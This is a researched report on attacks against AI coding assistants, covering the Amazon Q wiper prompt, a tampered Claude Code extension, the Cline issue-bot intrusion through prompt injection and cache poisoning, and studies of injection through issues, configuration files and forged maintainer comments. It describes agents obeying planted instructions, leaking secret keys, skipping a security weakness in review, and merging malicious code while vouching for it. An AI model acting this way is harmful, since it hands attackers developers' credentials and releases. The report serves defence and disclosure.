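More victims would have an assistant today. In August 2025, only a third to a half of the Nx victims had one of the three assistants. By mid-2026, 90% of developers in the JetBrains survey used coding agents at least weekly. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the survey covers every kind of agent, including some that malware cannot start from a terminal. Still, the Nx malware's attempts to use an assistant failed most often because the victim had none, and that would probably happen less often now.

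A more capable agent would also be less likely to search only the Nx folder or return thousands of licence files. But greater capability would not fix an expired login or remove a folder limit, and it could make a model better at recognising a suspicious request. In the same campaign that produced the Trivy extension, the attacker tried twice to give malicious instructions to a Claude-based code reviewer at another project. Cohen reports that the reviewer detected both attempts, although the second was worded more subtly.

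Refusal works less well when each step looks innocent. Udinmwen (2026), in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, describes how researchers hid an attack outside a project's files, in an internet address record, and Claude Code ran it while trying to fix an error. This attack differed in kind because no malware had started the assistant, but it exploited the same weakness as the later Nx requests, in that the model's decision was based on the visible task and the harmful part was elsewhere.

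Stronger agents would therefore probably make a simple file search like the one in Nx succeed more often, but an assistant has little advantage over an ordinary script for that task. They could make more difference to a design like Trivy's, in which the assistant has to work out which accounts and services it can reach. That design also exposes more of the crime to the model, which gives it more reason to refuse.

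### Later malware

Attackers have continued to target assistants, but often in other ways. *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (Antipov, July 2026), a Russian-language news report, describes SANDWORM_MODE, an npm worm that steals developers' keys and spreads through their coding assistants. It infects the assistants through a fake version of an MCP server, a program that gives an assistant extra tools. This is more like planting a malicious add-on than like the method of the Nx malware, which started the assistant with a single request. Other malware, such as the Miasma worm of June 2026, hides commands in assistants' settings files.

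Some attackers now steal credentials from AI coding assistants. Coker (2026), in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, reports a Symantec warning that the Aoki infostealer, a program that collects credentials from infected computers, can take the keys and tokens of several popular assistants, including Claude and Gemini. Ordinary code can do this without help from a model. A thief can use the stolen keys to run AI models at the victim's expense.

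Attackers do not always use the assistant available to them. In October 2026, someone published a tampered version of the Claude Code extension. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the copy of Claude Code inside was genuine and that the added code did not call it. Instead, the added code set up a conventional backdoor for remote login to the victim's computer, which does not depend on a model following the attacker's instructions.

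## How have attackers planted code and prompts in coding assistants themselves?

In July 2025 an intruder inserted a prompt into an official release of Amazon Q, instructing the assistant to wipe the user's computer and cloud account. In October 2026 an attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the extension marketplace for the code editor Cursor. Both attacks relied on stolen credentials and did not exploit any AI model. Faults in the planted code limited the harm.

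### The malicious Amazon Q release

Amazon Q's VS Code extension had more than 964,000 installs by July 2025, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, develops the extension in a public GitHub repository.

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, reconstructed the attack from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* gives this sequence:

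| Time (UTC), July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 13, 07:52 | An account named lkmanka58 posts a complaint in the repository, calling Amazon Q deceptive and useless |
| July 13, 19:26 | A different account adds a harmless-looking backup file |
| July 13, 19:41 | AWS's automation account creates a tag, a label for one state of the code, named "stability" |
| July 13, 20:10 | lkmanka58 puts the malicious prompt in the backup file |
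| July 13, 20:30 | lkmanka58 changes the packaging script on the main branch |
| July 17, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 |
| July 18, 23:21 | A pull request with three reviewers undoes the change to the packaging script |
| July 19, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0, without the malicious code |
| July 23, 14:02 | The news site 404 Media reports the attack |

The attacker split the malicious code between the backup file and the packaging script. The backup file contained the prompt and was stored under the "stability" tag, so the prompt never had to appear on the main branch. The changed script downloaded that file while building the extension and used it to replace a genuine source file. It did so only in production builds, so tests would have used the clean file. The attacker also gave the commit that changed the script the message and date of a genuine commit.

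Some reports date the clean version, 1.85.0, too late. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, says AWS released it on July 24, after security researchers raised the alarm on July 23. According to the release log, AWS released it on July 19, so 1.84.0 was the latest version for about 31 hours, and AWS removed the malicious code four days before the public learned of it.

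### The wiping prompt

The planted code was meant to start Amazon Q's separate command-line tool with approval prompts turned off and give it written instructions. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the instructions described the assistant as an agent with access to files and a command line, and gave it the goal of returning the computer to a "near-factory state".

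Corey Quinn describes the details in Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud. The assistant was supposed to delete the user's files, including the home directory, but leave hidden files alone. It was then supposed to find any AWS login profiles on the machine and use them to shut down servers, delete stored data and remove user accounts. It was also supposed to log the deletions in a local file.

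The Nx malware used the same method a month later, but in the Amazon Q attack the request arrived inside the vendor's own product.

The number of people in danger was much smaller than the number of installs. The request could reach a model only on computers that had both the extension and the command-line tool. The model would also have had to follow an instruction to destroy the user's files, which was at least as suspicious as the Nx request that Claude always refused in McCarty's tests. But if a model had complied even once, it could have destroyed a company's cloud systems.

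### Did Amazon merge the pull request?

A common version of the story is that Amazon accepted a stranger's malicious pull request. Quinn's summary says the request "got merged", and Advisor Perspectives' *Amazon's AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (2025) says Amazon approved it without spotting the commands. The story came from the intruder, who told 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request from an unknown account in late June and received "admin credentials on a silver platter".

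AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes a different route. In this account, the attacker obtained a GitHub token with excessive permissions from the project's configuration in CodeBuild, AWS's service for building and testing software. The attacker used the token to commit code to the repository, and the release process then included that code automatically.

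A second bulletin from AWS (2025) explains how the token leaked. CodeBuild can build each new pull request automatically, including those from strangers. It needs a GitHub token for this, and the token was in the build environment's memory. Because a build runs code from the pull request, the attacker could include code that extracted the token from memory. Nobody at Amazon had to approve the pull request first, and rejecting it after the build would have been too late. A pwn request exploits the same mistake on a different build service.

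The public logs are consistent with AWS's account. Bargury found that the account lkmanka58 had committed the malicious code under its own name, but found no pull request from it in June. The June pull request may still have existed, because the intruder may have used another account. Bargury also searched only one repository, while AWS says the attacker stole tokens for both that repository and the AWS software kit for .NET.

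The pull request has not been found. Bargury told The Stack, a technology news site, that no outsider had seen the commit that extracted the token. An attacker can hide such a commit by rewriting the pull request's history after the build has run, and The Stack reported that AWS was also deleting the attacker's activity from GitHub. The evidence suggests that a pull request started the attack, but only by triggering a build.

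More careful review of outside contributions would therefore not have protected the token. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that strong branch protection, mandatory signed commits or short-lived credentials might have prevented the attack. Branch protection could have stopped the attacker from changing the main branch without a second person's approval, even with the stolen token.

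A build pipeline was also the way into Cline, another coding assistant, but that attack began with a public comment to an AI bot.

### Why the prompt failed

AWS says the malicious code was "unsuccessful in executing" because of a syntax error. But it did run on users' machines, according to other accounts, including Wiz's report on a related weakness and an article in The Stack.

The vulnerability record reconciles these statements. According to the record, as quoted in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-8217*, the planted code ran when the extension started, but the syntax error prevented it from successfully calling the command-line tool. The prompt therefore never reached the assistant. The record rates the flaw 4.0 out of 10, or medium.

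The intruder said the failure was intentional. SC Media quotes them describing the code as "a wiper designed to be defective", meant as a warning and a test of whether Amazon would admit to poor security. This is consistent with AWS's explanation, because the attacker could have made the syntax error on purpose.

The intruder's behaviour somewhat supports the claim. Someone who wanted to steal data could have used the same access to add a hidden backdoor, and would have had little reason to contact a journalist. The careful concealment is only weak evidence of harmful intent, because even a harmless warning had to go unnoticed until the release.

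However, the attack was probably not a sudden reaction to the frustrations in the July 13 complaint. A follow-up post on Bargury's blog, mbgsec, reports that the account had created a repository a month earlier and used it to try to obtain AWS permissions under the name "code_whisperer". CodeWhisperer was an earlier name for Amazon's coding assistant, so the intruder was already interested in the product, but this doesn't settle whether the syntax error was deliberate.

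### Criticism of AWS's disclosure

Quinn objected that customers learned about the attack from the press. AWS had withdrawn version 1.84.0 without a security advisory, a vulnerability number or a changelog entry. Quinn also questioned AWS's statement that the attack had affected no customer resources. The prompt's log of deletions would have stayed on each victim's computer, where AWS could not read it.

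An AWS spokesperson replied in a statement published by SC Media and other outlets that security was the company's top priority and that it had quickly stopped an attempt to exploit "a known issue" in two repositories. The statement repeated that the attack had affected no customer resources. Quinn took "known issue" to mean that AWS had known of the weakness and failed to fix it in time. AWS has since said that it discovered the attack while investigating a CodeBuild flaw. It thanks researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences for their work on that flaw but does not say whether they reported it before the attack.

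AWS's account became more complete over two days. On the evening of July 23, AWS said only that someone had "attempted" a potentially unapproved change, and that the issue had not affected end users. The July 25 update acknowledged that AWS had distributed the malicious code and that existing installations of 1.84.0 still contained it, and told customers to remove them. It also gave the vulnerability number and described the leaked token, which answered part of Quinn's criticism.

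The syntax error also makes AWS's claim about customers more credible than it seemed to Quinn on July 23. If the error stopped the call on every machine, AWS could confirm that by reading the code, without inspecting anyone's computer.

Bargury still wanted to know when the attacker stole the tokens, how much access the tokens gave, and how long AWS's repositories had been vulnerable. In comments to The Stack, Bargury said the weakness had affected more than the two repositories AWS named, and asked whether AWS had silently fixed other attacks. AWS did not answer these questions in its bulletins.

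### CodeBreach

The Amazon Q attack led Wiz to examine other AWS projects that used CodeBuild. In August 2025, Wiz found that outsiders could take over four of AWS's public repositories, none of which contained a coding assistant. It disclosed the weakness in January 2026 in *CodeBreach*.

After the July attack, AWS had advised customers to stop automatic builds of pull requests from strangers. Among other methods, it suggested a filter that allows only trusted GitHub accounts to start a build. All four repositories had such a filter, but it treated the list of account numbers as a search pattern that lacked the two characters needed to require an exact match. As a result, any account whose number contained a trusted account's number could pass.

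An attacker would not have had to wait long for a suitable account number. GitHub numbers its accounts in sequence and adds about 200,000 a day. Some trusted maintainers had old account numbers with six digits, while new ones have nine, so a new number ending in a given maintainer's six digits appears once every million accounts, or about every five days. Wiz obtained matching numbers for all four repositories by creating many automated accounts at the right moment.

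Wiz demonstrated the full attack on only one repository, the AWS SDK for JavaScript. Wiz's pull request fixed a real bug but also added a dependency that extracted a GitHub token from the build's memory. The token belonged to an automation account with full control of the repository and several related ones, three of them private. Wiz then stopped and reported the problem.

The possible damage was much greater than in the Amazon Q attack. Wiz estimates that 66% of cloud environments contain the JavaScript kit. The AWS Console, the website where customers manage their cloud accounts, also uses it. A malicious release could have reached both the Console and those environments, although Wiz did not attempt one.

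AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirms that the filters could have let an outsider gain administrative permissions over the four repositories. AWS fixed the filters within 48 hours of Wiz's report. It also audited its other public repositories and concluded from its logs that nobody else had exploited the mistake. AWS attributes the problem to the configuration of those projects rather than to CodeBuild itself.

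That is accurate for the filter, but Wiz also found a gap in CodeBuild's defences. After the Amazon Q attack, AWS had added protection against reading tokens from memory, but it missed one process, and Wiz took the token from that process. AWS now protects that process too, but the token is still in memory, and Wiz warns that an attacker who gains higher privileges on the build machine could bypass the protection. Wiz considers it safer to prevent untrusted builds from starting, and CodeBuild now lets projects require a maintainer's approval first.

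### The tampered Claude Code extension

Cursor, which has its own coding agent, also lets users install extensions from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude Code. From 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time on October 29, 2026, Cursor's marketplace supplied tampered copies of the Claude Code extension. Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, listed version 2.1.313 as affected, and Cursor later added version 2.1.312.

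The malicious code collected information such as the computer's name and public internet address, the user's Git email address, and the names of environment variables, but not their values. It also tried to give the attacker lasting remote access through SSH, a standard system for logging in to another computer. It added the attacker's key to the list of accepted keys, tried to turn on the SSH service, and tried to open a connection through which the attacker could log in. Background scripts retried the connection about once a minute and could keep running after the user uninstalled the extension.

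According to Cursor, the backdoor would have failed on most machines because turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension normally did not have. This explanation does not cover computers where the service was already on, and some developers use it to reach their machines remotely. Cursor told anyone with the tampered extension to remove the leftover files and replace all credentials on the computer, even if the backdoor seemed to have failed.

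In *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, Cursor says that at most 5,000 users requested the affected versions that day and may have received a malicious copy. This figure is an upper limit on infections.

Cursor's marketplace caches extensions from Open VSX, and the attacker replaced the cached copies of Anthropic's extension. The versions on Open VSX were always clean, so a developer who inspected the extension there would have found nothing wrong. Cursor says that Anthropic did not publish the tampered copies and that the attack did not exploit a vulnerability in Anthropic's product.

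### How the attacker reached Cursor's marketplace

The attack began at Fireworks, a company that trained and ran AI models for Cursor. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. According to Cursor, Fireworks exposed this key, and the attacker used it to copy the records. The records came from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode, so Cursor could train models on the records.

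The key gave read-only access, but some of the records contained working credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. With these, the attacker entered online services that Cursor used for its business, and from there reached old source code, customer-support messages and more credentials. One of the stolen credentials let the attacker write to the marketplace's cache. Cursor says the attacker never reached the system it uses to ship its editor.

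Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks had two breaches in October. Fireworks discovered the first on October 6, and its investigators attributed it to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. In the second, on October 23 and 24, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider. Cursor does not say which breach exposed its key or who tampered with the extension, so the criminal group's link to the tampering remains unproven.

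Session records can contain credentials because coding agents read configuration files and command output. A company that keeps these records for training also keeps any secrets in them. Cursor estimates that the theft exposed the API credentials of fewer than 0.01% of its customers, but a few credentials were enough to start the intrusion. Cursor has since stopped using Fireworks to run its models, replaced all credentials in its internal systems and begun scanning more of its data for secrets.

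### How tampered assistants differ from other tampered software

Bargury told SC Media that the Amazon Q attack showed how coding agents "run privileged on your laptop" without the user in control. But an ordinary VS Code extension has the same access, so malicious code in one could delete the same files.

A stronger distinction is that an assistant can decide what to do on each machine. Koi's *amazons ai assistant almost nuked a million developers production environments*, an article from a company that sells extension security, argues that ordinary malicious extensions do only what they were programmed to do. The Amazon Q prompt could leave the assistant to find each victim's cloud accounts and choose the commands. As in the Nx attack, though, a fixed script could have done similar damage without the risk that the assistant would refuse.

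Automatic updates let a tampered assistant spread quickly. VS Code, like many other programs, updates extensions by default, so a developer who had installed Amazon Q months earlier could receive the tampered version, 1.84.0, without choosing to. Automatic updates also delivered the clean version 31 hours later.

These attacks are distinctive mainly because the harmful part can be plain language, which is especially hard to spot in a product that already contains many prompts. Itay Ravia of Aim Security told SC Media that editors and agents need safeguards that detect malicious prompts even when they come from a polluted extension. Detecting such prompts is harder than filtering text from strangers, because an assistant is supposed to follow its vendor's instructions.

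The Amazon Q attacker needed more than a plain-language prompt, however, and had to add ordinary code to download the prompt and start the command-line tool. Reviewers could find that code, and a mistake in it stopped the attack. The tampered Claude Code extension contained no malicious prompt.

Moore told The Stack that AI "wasn't the problem" in the Amazon Q attack but the bait, and that the real problem was poorly protected credentials. He is right about how the attacker got in, and his explanation also fits the Cursor attack, except that agent records helped leak the credentials there. But it understates what a working prompt could have done on a user's machine.

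An attacker can also gain this kind of control without altering the assistant. OECD's *Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant Vulnerability Exposes Cloud Credentials* (2026) describes a later flaw that let malicious settings in a project run code through an unaltered copy of Amazon Q. AWS will end support for Amazon Q's editor plug-ins on April 30, 2027, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer*, and is directing users to its newer coding assistant, Kiro.

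## How can a public comment to an AI bot lead to a tampered release?

Some open-source projects run coding agents in their build pipelines to answer bug reports and review proposed changes. Anyone with a GitHub account can write to such an agent, and if they get it to follow their instructions, they gain some or all of its access. In January 2026 an intruder used this weakness against Cline, an open-source coding assistant. In February someone used a stolen Cline publishing token to release a tampered version on npm.

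### Why projects put agents in their pipelines

Maintainers of popular projects struggle to keep up with pull requests and with issues, the public posts that report a bug or ask for a feature. AI agents can label issues, summarise long discussions, answer questions, suggest fixes and draft release notes, according to Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 report from the security company Aikido.

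The large AI companies offer ready-made actions for these jobs. In September 2026, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues searched GitHub and found about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that mentioned OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that mentioned Google's Gemini CLI Action (*GitInject*, 2026).

The programmer Simon Willison calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent can read private data, takes in untrusted text and can send information out. A bot that handles issues usually meets all three conditions because it runs with at least one token, reads what strangers write and replies in public.

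### Cline's issue bot

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude to sort each new issue. The Claude Code Action normally runs only for people with write access to the repository, but Cline let any GitHub user trigger it. Cline also let the agent run shell commands and edit files, although sorting issues requires neither. The workflow pasted the issue's title into the agent's instructions, mixing a stranger's text with the maintainers' own.

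In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes finding the flaw in late December and testing it on a copy of the repository. Khan wrote an issue title that presented installing a package as a routine step in the task. Claude installed the package in every attempt, and its install script ran Khan's code. Claude had no chance to inspect the script first, so it could have stopped the attack only by refusing to install the package.

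This gave an attacker little at first. The job's repository token let them read the code and write to issues but not change the code, and the only other secret they could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's models.

### From the issue bot to the release job

The bot could reach Cline's releases through GitHub's shared cache, which was open to every workflow on the main branch, even those that didn't use it. Another Cline workflow published a test version every night, using dependencies loaded from the cache. Willison (2026) explains that the issue bot and the nightly job stored these dependencies under the same name. Malicious files saved by the issue bot could then run inside the nightly job, which held the publishing tokens. This technique is called cache poisoning.

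GitHub does not let a job overwrite a cache entry, and the issue bot had no permission to delete one. But GitHub removes the least recently used entries when a project's cache grows beyond 10 GB. It did this once a day until November 2025 and has done it immediately since then. An attacker could fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to remove the genuine entries and put malicious ones in their place.

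Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, and the production workflow did not use the cache. Neither precaution could stop someone who stole the nightly tokens from publishing a production release. VS Code's marketplace and Open VSX issue tokens to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and production extensions. On npm, both kinds of release belonged to the same package.

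Khan tested only the first step, on the copy, and worked out the rest from Cline's workflow files. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) describes the same route to the publishing tokens.

The second half of the route does not require an AI bot. Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes a similar problem at Angular, Google's framework for building websites. An attacker could have used an ordinary script flaw in a neighbouring repository to reach the main one through a poisoned cache. Google has fixed the problem.

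### The real intrusion

Khan's copy of the repository was public, and someone else found its test issues, which had been visible since January 2. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the evidence from GH Archive, the public record that also helped explain the Amazon Q attack. On January 28, an account named glthub-actions, with a lowercase L in place of the first "i", opened an issue on Cline's real repository with a title copied from Khan's tests. Five minutes later, the account closed the issue and renamed it "user error". It opened and closed more issues over the next three days.

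Several of Cline's nightly jobs then failed between January 31 and February 3. Khan saw that the failures matched the traces of a cache-poisoning tool Khan had published earlier. The intruder had probably reached the release job, though Khan could not confirm that they got in through the issue bot.

The attack on the bot came 12 days before Khan's article of February 9, and the tampered release appeared eight days after it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives a common but incorrect account, in which an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan made it public. The intruder did not get the idea from the article, but probably got it from the public test copy.

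Bargury is highly confident that the owner of the glthub-actions account also published the tampered release, and thinks this person was a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw. Just before the Cline attack, the account targeted a test repository where the software company New Relic invited people to look for weaknesses. The tampered release also did far less harm than it could have.

The link between the account and the release is still an inference, because the public records show who attacked the bot but not who used the token three weeks later. Bargury relied on Raptor, an investigation tool built on Claude Code, and parts of its evidence needed checking. After publishing *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, Bargury added a note that two accounts in the records belonged to Khan. In a *Claude Code transcript* (2026) from the investigation, Bargury asks whether a web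 address in the evidence came from Khan's article instead of the attacker.

### The missed report and the wrong token

Khan had reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, by email and through GitHub's private reporting channel. Khan then wrote to a Cline developer on January 8, to the chief executive on January 18 and to the security address again on February 7. The only response was a ticket number. When Khan published the details on February 9, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. The intruder had attacked almost four weeks after the first report, so the same fix in early January would have prevented the intrusion.

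Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens on February 9. It replaced the tokens for the two extension stores, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. According to the post-mortem, Cline checked its work on npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline tokens for npm and Open VSX, and forwarded the claim to Cline. Cline replied on February 11 that it had revoked every exposed token. It had also audited all releases since December 21, including 41 on npm, and found no unauthorised ones. In the same message it called its slow response to the January report "unacceptable". After the tampered release, Cline told Khan that it should have investigated the warning about the tokens more carefully.

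The anonymous email fits Bargury's theory that a bug hunter was responsible, since a thief would have had little reason to warn anyone. But nobody has shown that the sender and the publisher were the same person.

### What version 2.3.0 did

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an install script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later.

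Developers and automated systems downloaded the tampered version about 4,000 times in those eight hours, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes an estimate of 90,000 downloads in a normal week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. The tampered version therefore seems to have reached most people who installed the tool from npm that morning. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack did not affect Cline's editor extensions, which had more than five million installs.

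Cline calls the added software, OpenClaw, benign and says the release delivered no malicious code. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also rates the overall impact as low. Likhith disagrees, because OpenClaw can run commands, read the whole disk and keep running in the background after the user removes Cline. Likhith also points to a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but it probably did not matter here because the script installed the latest version.

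None of these accounts reports that anyone took control of the installed copies, so the known harm was small. But an attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole credentials, which is why Bargury objects to Cline's "low severity" label.

StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Version 2.3.0 came from a user account and had no provenance attestation, while earlier versions had come from Cline's pipeline through trusted publishing. This seems to conflict with Cline's statement that it added support for trusted publishing after the attack, but the registry records that Likhith reproduces are good evidence that at least some earlier releases used trusted publishing. Cline may have kept the stored token for its nightly versions. In any case, trusted publishing could not protect the package while an old token still worked.

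### PromptPwnd and the vendors' own repositories

On December 4, 2025, 17 days before Cline added its bot, Aikido described the weakness behind the Cline attack. Daelman's report named the pattern PromptPwnd and covered workflows that give an AI strangers' text, powerful tools and valuable credentials. Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, found them at five or more Fortune 500 companies. It withheld details of most cases because the companies had not yet fixed the flaws.

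Google's repository for Gemini CLI used a Gemini model to sort incoming issues. Aikido tested a private copy of this workflow with test credentials and hid instructions in a bug report. The model followed them and wrote its secret keys into the text of the issue, where anyone could have read them if the repository had been public. It used only the issue-editing tool that the workflow gave it for sorting issues. Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido's report.

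Researchers later found similar flaws in other code from AI vendors. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines the workflow that labelled issues in OpenAI's Codex repository. The workflow accepted issues from any user, pasted each one into the prompt and passed the model's answer to a later script. OpenAI acknowledged the report. An example workflow supplied with Google's action for Gemini CLI had a related flaw, which was more serious because other projects copy examples. Google has since fixed the example.

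### How common the flaw is

Wang and colleagues also searched for the flaw across GitHub. They began with 1,033 actions that their sources listed as AI-assisted. Only 21 of these had a built-in way to control who could start the AI. They then used taint analysis, which marks any text that an outsider controls and follows it through a workflow to see where it ends up. They looked for two outcomes:

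- The text reaches the prompt of an agent that can act on it, as at Cline.
- The text reaches a model's prompt, and a later script uses the model's answer. The model may have no tools at all, but an attacker who can influence its answer can influence the script.

Wang and colleagues' analysis flagged 519 problems in 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. After reading each flagged workflow, they judged 496 of the problems exploitable. Of these, 343 were new. Other people had already reported the remaining 153, but the projects had not fixed them. The second outcome was much more common, with 419 cases against 103 for the first (26 workflows had both).

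The flaw was far more common with some actions than with others. The shares in this table come from dividing the confirmed cases by the number of workflows that used each action:

| Action | Built-in control over who can start it | Workflows | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action (Anthropic) | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex Action (OpenAI) | Yes | 492 | 14 | 3% |
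| Claude Code Base Action (Anthropic) | No | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| AI Inference (GitHub) | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |

Safe defaults probably explain much of the difference. The Claude and Codex actions don't run for outsiders unless a maintainer changes a setting, as Cline did. Projects also use these actions for different jobs. Many use AI Inference to summarise new issues, which requires it to read strangers' text. Of the 26 cases in which maintainers responded, seven involved a file called summary.yml, so a shared template may have spread the flaw.

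In 391 of the 496 cases, an attacker could change something on GitHub, from adding a label or comment to making more harmful edits. Wang and colleagues do not say how many could lead to a tampered release, which at Cline also required a shared cache and a badly separated token. They judged the cases by reading the workflows, without attacking the projects.

Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of the new cases for reporting, but 102 were in repositories with no private channel for security reports. They sent full reports for the other 85. In all, they received 26 responses, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases.

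### Attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, a tool for testing attacks on real workflows. It creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a workflow, submits a malicious issue or pull request, and checks what happened. They ran eleven attacks, five times each, on five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. At least one serious attack succeeded against each provider.

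Live tests matter because small details of the pipeline can determine whether an attack works. One successful attack took the repository token from a settings file, where GitHub's standard component for fetching code had left it. Isbarov and colleagues compared their results with three existing tests that simulate an agent's tools. Of 14 attack routes that worked on GitHub, the best simulation missed ten and the other two missed all 14.

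The most effective attacks used configuration files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which coding agents read for the project's instructions before they start work. When a bot reviews a pull request, the workflow fetches the proposed version of the project, which can include a new or altered configuration file. The agent then loads a stranger's text as if it came from the maintainers.

In one test, a pull request added security code with a subtle weakness, along with an instruction file stating that another team reviewed that kind of code. Claude followed the file and commented only on other matters, though it reported the weakness when the file was absent. Such an attack could help malicious code get through review and into a release without stealing anything or running any commands.

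The table shows how many of the attacks succeeded for each model:

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
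| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Most models resisted instructions in ordinary text, and the newest Claude and GPT models in the test also resisted those in the configuration files. The failed attacks are weak evidence of safety, because the researchers calculate that an attack that fails five times out of five could still have a success rate of up to 43%. Khan's tests also show how much the wording and set-up matter. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in the issue title every time in the copy of Cline's workflow, although two other Claude 4.5 models resisted every text attack in GitInject.

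The researchers made one change that favoured the attacker, switching the Gemini workflow to the riskier pull_request_target trigger so that it had access to secrets. They argue that a project would naturally choose this trigger if it wanted automatic reviews of outside contributions.

Beyond GitHub, two configuration-file attacks on Claude Code also worked in all five runs on GitLab, another code-hosting service, and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On Hugging Face, the token theft succeeded even when the instructions were in the pull request's description. Isbarov and colleagues reported every successful attack to the affected providers, so some of these results may no longer hold.

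### Forged authors and fake reviews

An agent can also make a dangerous mistake while doing what its user asked. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates attacks that disguise false information as data from a trusted source. An agent usually receives the comments on an issue as a structured list, with each author's name next to the text. An attacker can write a comment that imitates this structure, so that part of it looks like a separate comment by a maintainer. Ordinary software would treat it all as one comment, but a language model may interpret it as two, even if the imitation uses the wrong punctuation.

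Choi and colleagues demonstrated two such attacks on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In the first, a developer asked the agent to apply a maintainer's fix for a bug, and the agent ran a command from a forged maintainer comment. In the second, the developer asked the agent to review a pull request and merge it if it was safe. The pull request's description contained a fake record of the agent fetching the code and getting harmless code back. The agent approved the harmless code in the fake record and merged the actual, malicious code without reading it.

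All three tools showed an approval prompt before these actions. But the agent repeated the forged information in its explanation, so a user who relied on it would have had little reason to refuse. Checking the pull request separately would have exposed the attack, but the user would then have been doing the review by hand. In an unattended pipeline, there may be no one to approve or refuse the actions.

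In a separate test, Choi and colleagues measured how often six models mistook forged data for real data. The attacks succeeded 31% to 43% of the time when the data was in JSON, a common format for such lists. The researchers also tested an agent based on GPT-5.2 on simulated tasks such as email and banking. Ordinary prompt injection worked in 0.2% of attempts, while forged data worked in 49%. These tasks did not include code review, so the 49% figure may not apply there, but the results show that a model can be good at ignoring strangers' instructions and still treat their false data as real.

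Only one of the tested defences stopped every forged-data attack. It tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts how the agent may use it, but it also cut the share of normal tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reported flaws.

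## Can attackers profit from package names that models invent?

Researchers call it package hallucination when a model invents a package name. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers an invented name, puts malware in the package, and waits for an assistant to recommend it. Unlike the attacks on issue bots, slopsquatting doesn't require the attacker to send the assistant any text, because the model invents the name on its own.

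The attack costs little, and models still commonly invent package names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) tested five models from large AI companies and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. Evidence of real harm is limited. Someone has published malware under at least one invented name, but no well-documented case shows a victim installing such a package on a model's advice.

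### Why models invent plausible names

A language model writes a package name one token at a time, choosing tokens that fit the text so far. The assistant doesn't look up the name in a registry unless it has a search tool and uses it. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that the model relies on its memory of training data rather than verified information about packages.

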